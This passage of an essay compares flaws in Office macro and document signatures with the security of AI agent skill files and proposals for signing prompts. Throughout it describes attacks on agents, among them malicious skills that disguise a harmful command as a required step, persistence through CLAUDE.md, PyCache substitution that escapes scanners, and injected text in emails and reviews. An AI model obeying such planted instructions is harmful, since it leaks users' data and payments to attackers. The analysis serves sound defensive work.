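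The V3 hash still leaves out the compiled version of a macro, which Office stores alongside the source code and can run directly to save time. NVISO's *Tampering with Digitally Signed VBA Projects* (2020) describes an experiment by Didier Stevens, who signed a Word document whose macro displayed a message. He then replaced the compiled version with one that started the Windows calculator. The signature remained valid and the calculator opened, although anyone reading the source code would have found only the harmless message.

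Stevens thought this posed little risk to most organisations. The altered version runs only if the victim's copy of Office closely matches the one that produced it, and the attacker first needs a suitable document that the target organisation has signed. Microsoft closed the case because it had designed the signature to ignore compiled code. It said it would reconsider if someone found a method that worked remotely without deceiving the user or intercepting their communications.

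Under Microsoft's specification, the V3 hash also covers the source code but not the compiled version. Unless Office now recompiles signed macros before running them, the gap remains. The gap matters most to organisations that review macros before signing them, because a reviewer who reads only the source code may not have seen the code that Office runs.

### Partly signed documents

Signing the whole document has not reliably solved the problem of unsigned cells. Office offers a separate kind of signature for documents, which people use for contracts and invoices. When someone opens a signed document, Office displays the message "If anyone tampers with this document, the signatures will become invalid." *Every Signature is Broken* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2023) describes five kinds of attack that allowed tampering while the signature still appeared valid.

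A modern Word document is a ZIP package of smaller files. One holds the main text, and others hold the styles, the fonts or the names of people who have commented. A relationship file lists the parts that Word needs. When Bob signs a contract, Office hashes the parts on this list and signs the hashes. It also signs the entries already in the relationship file, but not the file as a whole. Changing a signed entry therefore invalidates the signature, but anyone can add new entries without invalidating it.

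The researchers call this a partial signature. The file format's standard permits it so that some content can change after signing. It was harmful only because Word displayed material from parts that someone had added later, along with the signed parts.

| Attack | Weakness | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Word displayed text from an added file meant for commenters' names, and this text could cover the original | A document signed by someone the victim trusted |
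| Content masking | Office did not sign fonts and styles missing from the list, so an attacker could connect them later and change how the text looked | A trusted person's signature on a document the attacker had prepared |
| Legacy wrapping | Office accepted a signature made for an old .doc file after an attacker moved it into a new .docx file | A trusted person's signature on a document the attacker had prepared |
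| Universal signature forgery | Office did not check that the signature covered the document's list of files | Any signature by a trusted signer in the same general format (XML), even on something other than an Office document |
| Malicious repair | Office offered to repair an irregular file, then displayed the attacker's document while checking the signature on the original | A signed document and a victim who agreed to the repair |

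The researchers blame the first three attacks on the standard and the other two on programming mistakes. The most powerful was universal signature forgery, which let an attacker write an entire document and attach a signature taken from something else, such as a login token issued by an organisation. Office then named that organisation as the document's signer, even if the organisation had never signed an Office document.

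The other attacks left more traces. Content injection could not reduce the number of pages, and copying all the text also copied the hidden original. A document altered through malicious repair lost its valid signature once the victim saved it. Office also described the signatures as partial in these cases, but only in the detailed view, and users could not find out which parts were signed. Documents that Office signed normally also had partial signatures, but Office did not describe them as partial.

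Rohlmann and colleagues tested Office 2013, 2016, 2019, 2021 and 365 on Windows, and all five attacks worked on every version. They also tested Office 2019, 2021 and 365 on a Mac, where the programs did not verify signatures. Office displayed a notice that a signature protected the document even if the signature file was empty.

The researchers also tested OnlyOffice, a rival office program, on Windows, macOS and Linux. It resisted universal signature forgery because it made the check that Microsoft had left out, but it was vulnerable to content injection, legacy wrapping and malicious repair, and partly vulnerable to content masking.

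The team left LibreOffice out of the evaluation because it warned of a problem with every signed Office document, altered or not. Warning about partial signatures is reasonable, but users could not rely on this warning to tell a genuine contract from an altered one, so it was as uninformative as Office's yellow macro bar.

The attackers added material that Office displayed but did not hash. They left the hashed data unchanged and did not break the cryptography. The researchers conclude that security tests for signed documents must cover what the program displays as well as the data it checks. They recommend signing the whole relationship file and checking the signature before any repair. The competing OpenDocument standard already requires a signature to cover nearly everything in the package.

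Microsoft acknowledged the findings in 2022 and paid the researchers a reward, but decided that the flaws did not need immediate attention. By June 2023 it had stopped four of the five attacks in the retail version of Office 2021, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office application*. The fifth, universal signature forgery, still worked, although the researchers had proposed a simple check to prevent it. The long-term edition of Office 2021, which many organisations choose because it changes less often, had received none of the fixes.

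Simon Rohlmann called the signatures "practically worthless", which is fair if a reader relies on what is on the screen. He also said he could not judge how widely people used the signatures.

The researchers also found a problem that signing the whole package would not solve. A Word document can include a picture by giving its web address, and Word downloads the picture when someone opens the document. The signature covers the address but not the picture. If a signed contract displayed its price list as a linked picture, whoever controlled the address could change the prices without invalidating the signature.

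### AgreeTo and the abandoned web address

The developer of a modern Outlook add-in submits a manifest, a file that specifies which web page Outlook loads and what the add-in may do with the user's email. Microsoft reviews and signs the manifest, then lists the add-in in its store. The program itself stays on the developer's server, and Outlook downloads it again each time the user opens the add-in.

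In December 2022 Microsoft signed the manifest for AgreeTo, an Outlook add-in for scheduling meetings. It was a genuine product, and its companion Chrome extension had about 1,000 users. The developer last updated the extension in May 2023 and later abandoned the project. Google removed the extension in February 2025, but Microsoft still listed the add-in.

The manifest pointed to an address at Vercel, a web hosting company. Once the developer's site was gone, anyone could claim the address. An attacker claimed it and put up a fake Microsoft sign-in page, which AgreeTo users saw inside Outlook. After they entered their passwords, the page sent them to Microsoft's real sign-in page, so they probably assumed the first attempt had failed.

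The security company Koi discovered the attack in February 2026 and called AgreeTo the first known malicious Outlook add-in in actual use. Koi got into the attacker's poorly protected collection system and found more than 4,000 stolen Microsoft account credentials, along with credit card numbers and answers to banking security questions. Some of this data may have been stolen outside Outlook, because the same attacker ran at least 12 sets of fake pages imitating different companies, and Koi describes the add-in as just one of the attacker's channels.

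The add-in's manifest let it read and change users' emails, which was reasonable for a scheduling tool. The attacker gained this permission along with the address, but used only the fake sign-in page.

Microsoft's signature was valid throughout, and it correctly showed that Microsoft had approved the manifest and that nobody had changed it since. But more than three years later, Outlook relied on that approval to load whatever the address supplied, so the attacker did not have to submit anything for review.

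Microsoft had removed AgreeTo from its store by 12 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported advice that users delete it and reset their passwords. The removal did not change how add-ins were approved. Idan Dardikman of Koi described the problem to The Hacker News as "approve once, trust forever", and said it affected any marketplace that reviews a manifest without checking what its URL serves afterwards. Koi sells monitoring for such changes, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the AgreeTo case supports it.

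Microsoft could instead have required the manifest to include a hash of the add-in's program. Outlook would then have refused the fake sign-in page because its hash didn't match. But developers would need a new signature for every correction. Microsoft could also check addresses regularly, which would give developers more freedom but leave users exposed between checks. The same choice arises when a skill file has an AI agent fetch instructions from a website.

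### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who has a trusted signer's private key can sign malicious macros without exploiting a gap in the signature or an abandoned address. Stevens notes in NVISO's article that a determined attacker could buy or steal a code-signing certificate. He considers this easier and more reliable than tampering with someone else's signed document if the target company accepts macros with any valid signature.

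Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, installed drivers signed with stolen keys. Drivers are programs that run deep inside Windows, and these had valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate that July. Researchers then found a related driver signed in the name of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

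The signatures covered each driver in full, so there were no unsigned cells or outside content that Windows could have missed. Windows checked the signatures correctly and identified the companies that owned the keys, but those companies had not made the drivers. Revocation was the right remedy for a stolen key, but it came only after the worm had been spreading for months.

Timestamps make the date of revocation important. Suppose a thief steals Alice's key on 1 March and signs a malicious macro on 5 March with a genuine timestamp. Alice discovers the theft on 1 June. If the certificate authority dates the revocation 1 June, software that follows the rule described by SignPath will keep accepting the macro, because the thief signed it before that date. If the authority backdates the revocation to 1 March, the software will reject the macro, but it will also reject everything Alice signed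 in those three months, and she may not know when the theft happened.

A thief can exploit an expired certificate if software doesn't check timestamps properly. SignPath found such a flaw in the extension installer for Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers. In some circumstances, the installer did not check whether a trustworthy service had issued the timestamp, so a thief could sign with an expired certificate and make the signature appear to date from before the certificate expired. Owners may stop guarding a certificate after it expires, or not bother to revoke it if it is stolen, because they think it is useless. Microsoft planned to fix the flaw in autumn 2019, and SignPath confirmed by May 2020 that newer versions no longer had it.

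### Four kinds of signature failure

These cases involve four kinds of failure, and each needs a different repair.

| Kind of failure | Examples | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The ToolPak's cells, type libraries in macro projects, partly signed documents | Sign everything that affects what the program does or displays |
| Broken verification | Universal signature forgery, Office on the Mac, the Visual Studio installer | Correct the program that checks the signature |
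| Content fetched after signing | Linked pictures, AgreeTo | Sign a hash of the content, or keep checking the address |
| Compromised signer | Stuxnet | Revoke the certificate and protect keys better |

A fix for one kind of attack may not stop another. Even if Microsoft had signed every cell of the ToolPak, a thief with Microsoft's key could still have signed a malicious copy. A flawless signature check would still have accepted AgreeTo's manifest. Revoking a certificate because a signature doesn't cover all of one macro project punishes a signer whose key is safe, and may disable many macros that nobody has altered.

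Some attacks also combine two kinds of failure. The altered ToolPak read its library's location from an unsigned cell, then loaded an unsigned library from that location. Microsoft needed to fix both steps, because the cells could also carry commands that did not need a malicious library.

Incomplete coverage is the hardest to eliminate because some gaps let people edit a document after it is signed. If a signature covered an entire expenses form, it would stop an attacker from redirecting the form's macro, but it would also become invalid when an employee entered the price of a train ticket. The form's designer has to separate the cells that direct the macro from those that employees fill in, and sign only the cells that direct the macro.

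## Skill files that instruct AI agents

A skill file tells an AI agent how to do a kind of task and may come with programs for the agent to run, which makes it the closest counterpart to a macro document. It is harder to divide into signed and unsigned parts than an expenses form, because nearly all of its text is meant to direct the agent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted it, including Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

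### The parts of a skill

A skill is a folder. According to Agent Skills, the format's website, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a description and instructions. The folder can also hold programs, reference documents and templates.

The company with the bill-paying agent could turn its procedure into this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: pay-supplier-invoices
description: Pays approved supplier invoices. Use when
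  someone asks to pay, schedule or check an invoice.
---
1. Run scripts/find_duplicates.py and report any invoice
   that the company has already paid.
2. Pay approved invoices on the last Friday of the month.
3. Get a second approval for anything above £10,000.
4. Never change a supplier's bank details without
   telephoning the number on file.
```

The lines between the dashes are the header, and the rest is the instructions. Step 1 refers to a small program in the same folder. The other steps are written only in English, which the agent has to understand and act on. An accounts manager who can't write VBA could write this skill or change the £10,000 limit.

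### How an agent finds and loads a skill

An agent may have dozens of skills installed, and reading them all for every request would be slow and expensive, so it loads them in stages. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes these stages for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Suppose Priya in accounts asks the company's agent to pay an invoice.

1. At the start of the session, the agent's software gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. This takes about 100 tokens per skill.
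2. The model compares Priya's request with the descriptions, decides that pay-supplier-invoices fits, and reads the rest of SKILL.md.
3. The agent follows the instructions and runs find_duplicates.py. Normally the model receives only the program's output and never sees its code.

The model's choice in the second stage is a judgement and can be wrong. If the description said only "Handles invoices", the model might not load the skill when Priya asked about a payment. An attacker can exploit the model's reliance on descriptions by writing one that fits many valuable tasks. Li and colleagues point out that nothing checks whether the instructions match the description. Users can avoid relying on the model's choice by calling a skill by name.

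The third stage can hide an attack from the agent. If find_duplicates.py sent the company's invoices to a stranger and then printed "No duplicates found", the model would receive only that message.

### The authority of a skill's text

Once someone installs a skill, the agent gives its text the same authority as instructions from the operator (the company or developer that set up the agent). Li and colleagues explain that the skill's name and description go into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request, and that the agent treats the rest of the skill as an extension of that prompt. This is appropriate for a company's own payment procedure, but a stranger's skill gets the same authority, and nothing marks its text as untrusted.

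A model may not follow an instruction in a skill, even when the skill has high authority. Destefanis warns that the model "may read, defer, or skip" the instruction, however firmly the author words it. A macro, by contrast, runs the same code every time. For a rule that must always hold, Destefanis recommends a hook, a check that the agent's software runs automatically at fixed points and that can block an action. The company should therefore enforce its £10,000 limit with a hook or in the payment system, as well as stating it in the skill.

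The header can also list the tools a skill may use, but the standard doesn't require an agent's software to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when authorising actions, while another Anthropic product, the Agent SDK, ignores it. An administrator therefore can't tell from the list what the skill will be able to do without knowing which product will run it.

In one large experiment, coding agents usually obeyed malicious skills. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models each turn 471 harmful commands into innocent-looking skills, 2,826 in all. The paper's example presents the theft of a password file as a required step before the real work. Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in about 96% of runs, and another coding agent, Qwen Code, in 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem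 in only 1.99% of the 5,629 runs. Most failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it.

Three language models judged whether each attack had worked. They agreed no better than chance on the Qwen Code runs, which makes the Qwen Code figure less certain, although a check against human judgements supported it. The experiment began with the skill already installed, so it doesn't measure how many people would install one.

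### One approval at installation

A user approves a skill once, when installing it. Li and colleagues explain that this approval does not expire, covers any action the agent can take, and still applies if the author later changes the file. The approval resembles Office 2000's exception for installed add-ins and templates.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated in December 2025. The researchers presented their skill, "GIF Creator", as an image converter. Once a user had approved it, it could download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware without prompting the user again.

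A malicious skill can also keep influencing an agent after the user deletes the skill. Many agents read files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md for standing instructions at the start of every session. A skill that can write to the disk can add a line to one of these files, and the agent will keep following it in later sessions. Melissa used Word's Normal.dot template in much the same way.

People often get skills from public collections, which hold hundreds of thousands. Li and colleagues say the major collections don't require a security review before publication. Some scan what they publish, but *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three collections that advertised security checks. These were among 400 malicious skills that the researchers confirmed in a set of 150,000.

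Attackers often reuse old methods. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a large public collection, and found that 607 of them told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, much like Emotet's false instructions to click Enable Content. The 703 skills came mostly from a few large campaigns, so they may be a poor guide to what other attackers will try. Li and colleagues report that one campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

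### How many skills are dangerous

The best-known figures come from two early 2026 studies and seem to conflict. One study found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills, while the other confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 1 in 630. Both covered the same two public collections, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and had the same first author, Yi Liu.

The 26.1% comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills in December 2025. They analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates, very short skills, ones not in English and ones whose source had disappeared. Their software searched the instructions and programs for 14 suspicious patterns, and 8,126 skills contained at least one.

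The researchers used "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberate attacks, careless programming and anything else that could enable harm, even if the author meant none. For example, a skill counted as vulnerable if it installed another program without specifying the version, because an attacker might later tamper with that program. Skills for security testing had the highest vulnerability rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate testing tools resemble attacks. Judged against human-assigned labels, the software found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of its alarms were correct.

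Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, wanted to find deliberate attacks. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

- Software searched for suspicious patterns, with a language model to help interpret the prose, and flagged 4,287 skills.
- The researchers ran all 4,287 in isolated containers holding fake passwords and keys, and watched what they did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
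- Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The operators of the collections removed all 157. A single attacker had made more than half of them, using a template to impersonate well-known brands.

The first figure therefore measures how many skills contain something risky, and the second how many the researchers confirmed were malicious. Skills by honest but careless authors can raise only the first figure. Even the worst patterns in the first study, which Liu, Wang and colleagues thought strongly suggested malicious intent, appeared in 5.2% of skills, more than thirty times the rate of confirmed attacks. A suspicious pattern is evidently weak evidence of intent, since fewer than 4% of the skills that the second study flagged turned out to be malicious.

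The count of 157 is also a minimum. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so an attack that waited longer could go undetected. The researchers checked 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks. If that sample was typical, there were about 80 more among the flagged skills alone. Most of the 413 contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, and the researchers did not count these as attacks. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

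*Scan Before You Install*, a smaller study from October 2026, suggests that most vulnerabilities are minor. Three independent analysts checked a scanner's findings on 2,197 skills. They confirmed 53 findings and rated 41 low in severity, 11 medium and one high. Five of the underlying flaws let an outside source supply instructions that the agent would follow in later sessions.

Of the 632 vulnerabilities that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in the malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in program files. This may be the most important finding for anyone hoping to reuse the defences against macros, because an agent that refused to run any bundled program would still read most of the malicious instructions.

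### A stated level of verification

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that an agent's software should treat every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it has a valid signature. Asking a person to approve every consequential action is safer in principle, but Metere expects busy people to approve everything, as many Office users did.

Metere's solution, published in May 2026, is to attach a manifest to each skill. This is a structured list that states, among other things, which actions the skill needs, who signed it, its version number and its level of verification. The signature covers the manifest and the skill together. The level then determines when the software must ask a person:

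| Level | What someone has established | When the software asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about how the skill behaves | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it needs only the listed actions | Before irreversible actions that are not on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | As for Declared, but the software also checks its records during the session and stops if they don't match |
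| Formal | A program has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for Tested |

An irreversible action is one that the software can't undo by itself, such as sending an email or making a payment. If the invoice skill were unverified, Priya would have to approve each of the month's 60 payments. If it were at the Declared level and payments were on its list, the software would make them without asking her, but would stop if the skill tried to email someone. Metere is inconsistent on this last point, writing elsewhere that the software should refuse unlisted actions outright. He describes the Formal level as an aspiration.

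Some of the rules address problems that signed macros had. The software rejects an old version of a skill if it has already seen a newer one, which would have helped against attackers who sent old signed copies of Microsoft's Analysis ToolPak. A signer can assign only the levels the company has authorised it to. The agent can't raise a skill's level during a session, and someone must verify the skill again after any change.

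A skill can earn the Tested level only if, after a run, the actual changes to a chosen set of files or other objects match the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and completed. They must match one for one, by action and target. If the log records only that the agent deleted draft.txt, but ledger.xlsx has disappeared as well, the skill fails. It also fails if the log records a deletion and the file is still there.

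The criterion compares the action and target, but not the contents. If an agent with approval to write to payments.csv writes a criminal's account number there, the check passes. For a company that pays bills, this is probably the attack that matters most. The check can also miss a skill that reads confidential files and secretly sends them elsewhere, because the files don't change. Metere acknowledges both limits.

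The evidence for the criterion is narrow. In 27,000 simulated runs, Metere's software caught every inserted fault and raised no false alarms. But the faults were exactly the mismatches the criterion defines, such as a change with no record, so a correctly written program could hardly have missed them.

A second experiment used 9,724 requests, about half of them hostile, written by language models from ten families. An unprotected system blocked none of the hostile requests. Metere's open-source software blocked 76.3% of them and no legitimate ones, and a fuller version blocked 80.2% of them and 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere says the hostile requests that got through contained no working attack, for instance because the model had written them incorrectly. The software also scanned for sensitive data, so the experiment didn't measure the criterion's effect separately.

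Both experiments used a system from Metere's own company, Enclawed. Neither measured whether the levels would reduce the number of approvals people have to give or make people consider the remaining ones more carefully, which is the main practical reason to adopt the levels.

### The file inspected and the file that runs

Verification also depends on examining the right file. *PyCache Trap* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) showed that after someone inspects and approves a skill's program, the agent can still run something else.

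Their attack uses a feature of Python, a common language for the programs in skills. To save time, Python can keep a compiled copy of a program in a cache file and load that copy instead of the readable source. It checks whether the cache looks current, but not whether the code in it came from that source. An attacker can therefore put a harmless source file in a skill for reviewers to read, along with a malicious cache file for Python to run.

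Didier Stevens found a similar gap in signed macros, where Office's signature did not cover the compiled versions. A signature on a whole skill folder would cover the cache, but if the attacker is the publisher, it would only confirm that the malicious cache is the one the attacker supplied. A trusted signer who read only the source could also give such a skill Metere's Declared level in good faith.

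The researchers built the attack into 100 skills and tested them on seven scanners. Each scanner passed between 94% and 100% of the skills, and none identified what the hidden code did. Five of the seven had blocked every example of an earlier attack that hid malicious instructions in the skill's text, so they could catch attacks in the files they read.

Liao and colleagues propose compiling the source again and comparing the result with the supplied cache. This caught all 100 substitutions, and an attacker can't defeat it by rewording the instructions. Their full scanner, which also looks for other attacks, caught 92.8% of malicious skills in a broader test but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. To counter this attack, a company could also delete any supplied cache before approving a skill, since Python can make a new one from the source.

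### What administrators can enforce

Companies that use agents can already control where skills come from. In Claude Code, administrators can deploy settings that Anthropic says users can't override, except in a few cases where a user's stricter choice still applies. On Windows, they can store these settings in a part of the registry that ordinary users can't change, as with Office 2000's list of trusted signers.

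One setting lists the approved marketplaces for plugins, which are packages that can contain skills. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and whenever it installs or updates a plugin. An empty list blocks every marketplace, but there are no restrictions if the administrator sets no list. Skills can also arrive as folders inside a software project, which a list of marketplaces doesn't by itself cover.

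In June 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a public preview of a setting with the same name for Copilot's command-line tool and for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI's Codex has its own configuration file for administrators, requirements.toml.

Companies can also distribute skills centrally. In Claude, an organisation can stop members from publishing to its shared library, let them publish freely, or require a review. Anthropic says that when review is required, each new version waits for approval and nobody can approve their own. For company policies, Anthropic suggests that an engineer write the skill from the policy owner's text and that the owner approve every change. If the company distributes the skill as a plugin from its own marketplace, automatic updates are off by default, so employees' agents may keep following the old policy until an administrator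 turns updates on.

Programs that call Claude through its API get the latest version of a skill unless the developer specifies a version. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* warns that anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the company's agents do. It tells companies to pin each skill to a specific version and give every update a full security review.

Anthropic also scans skills for malicious content. Its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says scanning has been on by default since October 2026 for Enterprise organisations that had not already chosen a setting. A skill that fails is blocked unless someone with the right permission allows that version. The scan skips skills the organisation already had when scanning was turned on, skills that members create with Claude, and skills uploaded through the API. Anthropic cautions that passing the scan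 doesn't guarantee a skill is safe.

None of these controls checks a publisher's signature. The settings for Claude Code and Copilot check which marketplace a plugin came from, so anyone who can publish in an approved marketplace can reach the company's agents. Office had the same weakness when an administrator put a SharePoint site in the trusted zone. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also lets a marketplace's owner tie a plugin to a particular commit, a saved state of its files identified by a hash. This locks the plugin's contents, as a signature would, but doesn't show who approved them.

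Anthropic leaves signing to the customer. It advises companies to compute checksums (hashes of the files) when they review a skill and to verify them at deployment. It also recommends signed commits, which record whose key signed each change. A company that follows this advice has to build the check itself and prevent its agents from loading a skill that fails.

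## Proposals to sign prompts

In prompt signing, someone attaches a digital signature to the instructions for an AI system, and software checks the signature before the system receives them. The controls on skills and plugins lack this check. Researchers and companies have published several designs since 2024, although the earliest used "signed" to mean something other than digitally signed.

### Secret words for commands

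*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) considers an email assistant that can delete messages. If a stranger's email contains "delete all emails", the assistant may obey it even though the user only wants a summary. Suo's solution was to give the real deletion command a secret name, "toeowx".

When the user types "Please delete this file", a second language model, the encoder, changes it to "Please toeowx this file". Suo adjusted the assistant's model to turn "toeowx" into a working deletion command and "delete" into an invalid one. Emails don't pass through the encoder, so a "delete" in an email has no effect.

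The encoder therefore "signs" on the user's behalf, but the signature covers only the command word. The assistant's own model checks the signature, and it receives the secret word in the same input as the attacker's text.

"Toeowx" is a password, not a digital signature. It is the same whichever file the user wants to delete, and anyone who learns it can use it. Suo acknowledges that the method works only if the word stays secret.

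Suo tested two adjusted models against attacks that were ordinary deletion requests without the secret word. Neither model produced the deletion command, but one failed to carry out about a quarter of the user's genuine commands in a test with several languages. Suo reports no attempt to trick the assistant into revealing the word, which would be an attacker's obvious next step.

### Signed trust labels

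*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses real digital signatures. The application that assembles the prompt divides it into segments and labels each one with its type, its source and a rating of trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It then signs each segment's text and label together.

The application signs untrusted segments too. A valid signature on a customer's restaurant review shows only that the application labelled the review as untrusted and that nobody has changed it since. The signatures are meant to stop the customer from ending the review early and adding a fake segment labelled "trusted". A gateway program between the application and the model checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails.

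The model then receives the text with its labels. Current models have not been trained on what these labels mean, so Peh adds a paragraph telling the model never to treat untrusted segments as instructions.

Peh asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Some reviews contained a fake end marker and a note telling the model to give a rating of 100. The models obeyed the note in 260 of 300 attempts without Peh's labels and paragraph, and never obeyed it with them.

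The signatures contributed nothing to this result. The gateway let the attacker's note through because it was inside a correctly labelled segment with a valid signature. The model then ignored the note because of the label and the added paragraph. Peh did not test unsigned labels, which would presumably have worked just as well. The signatures mattered only in a separate test, where the gateway rejected a forged "trusted" segment.

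The 300 attempts also used one kind of attack, and the attacker could not adapt to the added paragraph. Even if the attempts had been independent, zero successes in 300 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. Peh describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

*A2AS* (2025) proposes a related scheme that puts a short hash in the tags around each prompt so that software can validate the prompt before the model processes it. Unless the hash depends on a secret key, an attacker who can change the prompt can also calculate a new hash.

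### Authenticated prompts and context

An agent also writes instructions for itself. If Priya in accounts asks it to pay this month's invoices, it may break the job into smaller prompts, such as "read the next invoice" and "pay this supplier £8,400". A signature on Priya's request would not cover them. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) extends signing to these derived prompts.

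The agent's software signs each prompt, including its record of Priya's request, with the agent's own private key. The signature covers the prompt's text and a policy that lists what the prompt permits and forbids. A prompt derived from another also carries the text and signature of both its parent prompt and Priya's original request. Rajagopalan and Rao call this added information the prompt's lineage. Software can use the lineage to trace an instruction to its origin or to compare a late step with Priya's request.

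A derived prompt cannot gain authority. It permits only what its parent, the tool and the organisation all permit, and it forbids anything that any of them forbids. Where they set different limits, the strictest applies. Suppose the agent is about to call the payment tool:

- Priya's request permits reading invoices, reading the supplier list and making payments of up to £10,000.
- The tool's policy permits payments and refunds of up to £50,000.
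- The company's policy permits reading invoices, payments and refunds, with a limit of £25,000.

The derived prompt permits only payments of up to £10,000. Any prompt the model derives from it can't restore refunds or raise the limit, because each step can only remove permissions. Rajagopalan and Rao prove this from the way the policies combine, so it holds however an attacker words an instruction.

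Software at each tool checks the signature and the policies before the tool runs. The model does none of the checking and needs no special training. A malicious invoice may still mislead the model, but the software limits what the model can do as a result.

The second part of the design, authenticated context, protects the agent's record of what has happened during a session. After each action, the software calculates a new hash:

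new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + signature on the request + result of the action)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus signs mean that the software joins the pieces together. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the hashes form a chain. If someone later inserts "the finance director approved this payment" into the record, the hashes no longer match and the software detects the change. Each request also contains a sequence number, so the software can reject an old request that someone sends again.

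A tool can require proof that an earlier step took place. For example, a payment tool could refuse to run unless the record contains a signed second approval.

The hash chain protects the record from later changes, but it can't show that its contents were true to begin with. If the agent opens a malicious invoice in the normal way, the invoice's text enters the chain as a genuine result.

### The 100% detection result

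Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives. They describe one representative attack from each of six categories, but they don't say how many attacks or legitimate requests they tested. They left the full details for appendices to a later version. The categories also closely match the system's own mechanisms. For example, the replay category tests whether sequence numbers stop replays.

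Rajagopalan and Rao's companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), reports the same perfect score on 174 test cases. These cover only 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across different agent frameworks and configurations.

Both papers test attacks that the researchers chose, and neither describes letting an attacker see a failure and try something else. An adaptive attacker would be very unlikely to forge a signature, but could look for harmful actions that the policy permits. If the policy allows payments of up to £10,000 to any account, a malicious invoice could persuade the agent to send £8,400 to a criminal, even though every signature was valid and no prompt had gained authority.

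Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing their biggest limitation, because the system can enforce a policy but can't ensure that it is complete. In the companion paper, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so forgetting one leaves the agent with more freedom.

The first paper misleadingly credits signature checks with stopping injected instructions. If a malicious document causes the model to write a harmful prompt, the agent's software will sign that prompt like any other. The companion paper describes this case more accurately. In its example, a policy stops the agent from reading a credentials file "despite valid signature from the authenticated LLM".

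The system relies partly on another model to catch attacks that reword a forbidden request. That model judges whether a step has departed from the original request. The researchers class this layer as advisory, and it is less certain than a signature check.

Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which has an interest in the result because the system extends its platform. Rao works for ROOST. The proof about authority holds under its assumptions, but the 100% figure is weak evidence of how the system would fare against a determined attacker.

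### Checking a directive before the agent starts

The commercial design most like macro signing comes from Keyfactor, which sells software for managing certificates and signatures. Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?* calls a signed instruction to an agent a "directive".

An authorised employee sends the directive to a central signing service, which keeps the private key in tamper-resistant hardware. Before signing, the service checks whether that person may sign that kind of directive. A security team might be allowed to sign access rules, and an engineering team to sign instructions for releasing software. The company can require two signatures for high-risk directives.

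Keyfactor recommends signing text if someone writes it before the agent uses it, an identifiable person or team has the authority to issue it, and an unauthorised version could do real harm. The company's bill-paying procedure meets all three conditions. Keyfactor excludes users' chat messages, documents the agent retrieves, results from tools and anything the model writes while working. Rajagopalan and Rao's system, by contrast, signs the prompts that an agent derives as it works.

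Before the agent starts, a small program checks that the signature matches the directive, that the certificate leads back to the company's own certificate authority, and that the timestamp is recent enough. If any check fails, the agent does not start. If a long-running agent receives new directives, the program checks each one.

The model then receives the directive as ordinary text. It does not need the signature, because the program has already decided whether to let the directive through.

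The signature covers the whole directive, so this design avoids the unsigned cells that let attackers misuse Microsoft's Excel add-ins. But even a change to the line endings invalidates the signature, so the company must make sure its tools don't reformat directives on the way to the agent.

Keyfactor advertises that the signature check can work offline. But to find out whether the certificate authority has revoked a certificate, the program needs a network connection or a revocation list packaged with the agent. If someone discovers that a signing key was stolen after the company builds the package, the packaged list won't include that key's certificate.

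### Verifying text and enforcing its authority

Making an agent obey only signed text takes two steps. Software first verifies the text, and something must then give that text authority over everything else the agent reads. Readers may take the word "signed" to mean that both have happened.

In every design here except Suo's, ordinary software can do the first step exactly without involving the model, so an attacker can't manipulate the model into accepting a bad signature.

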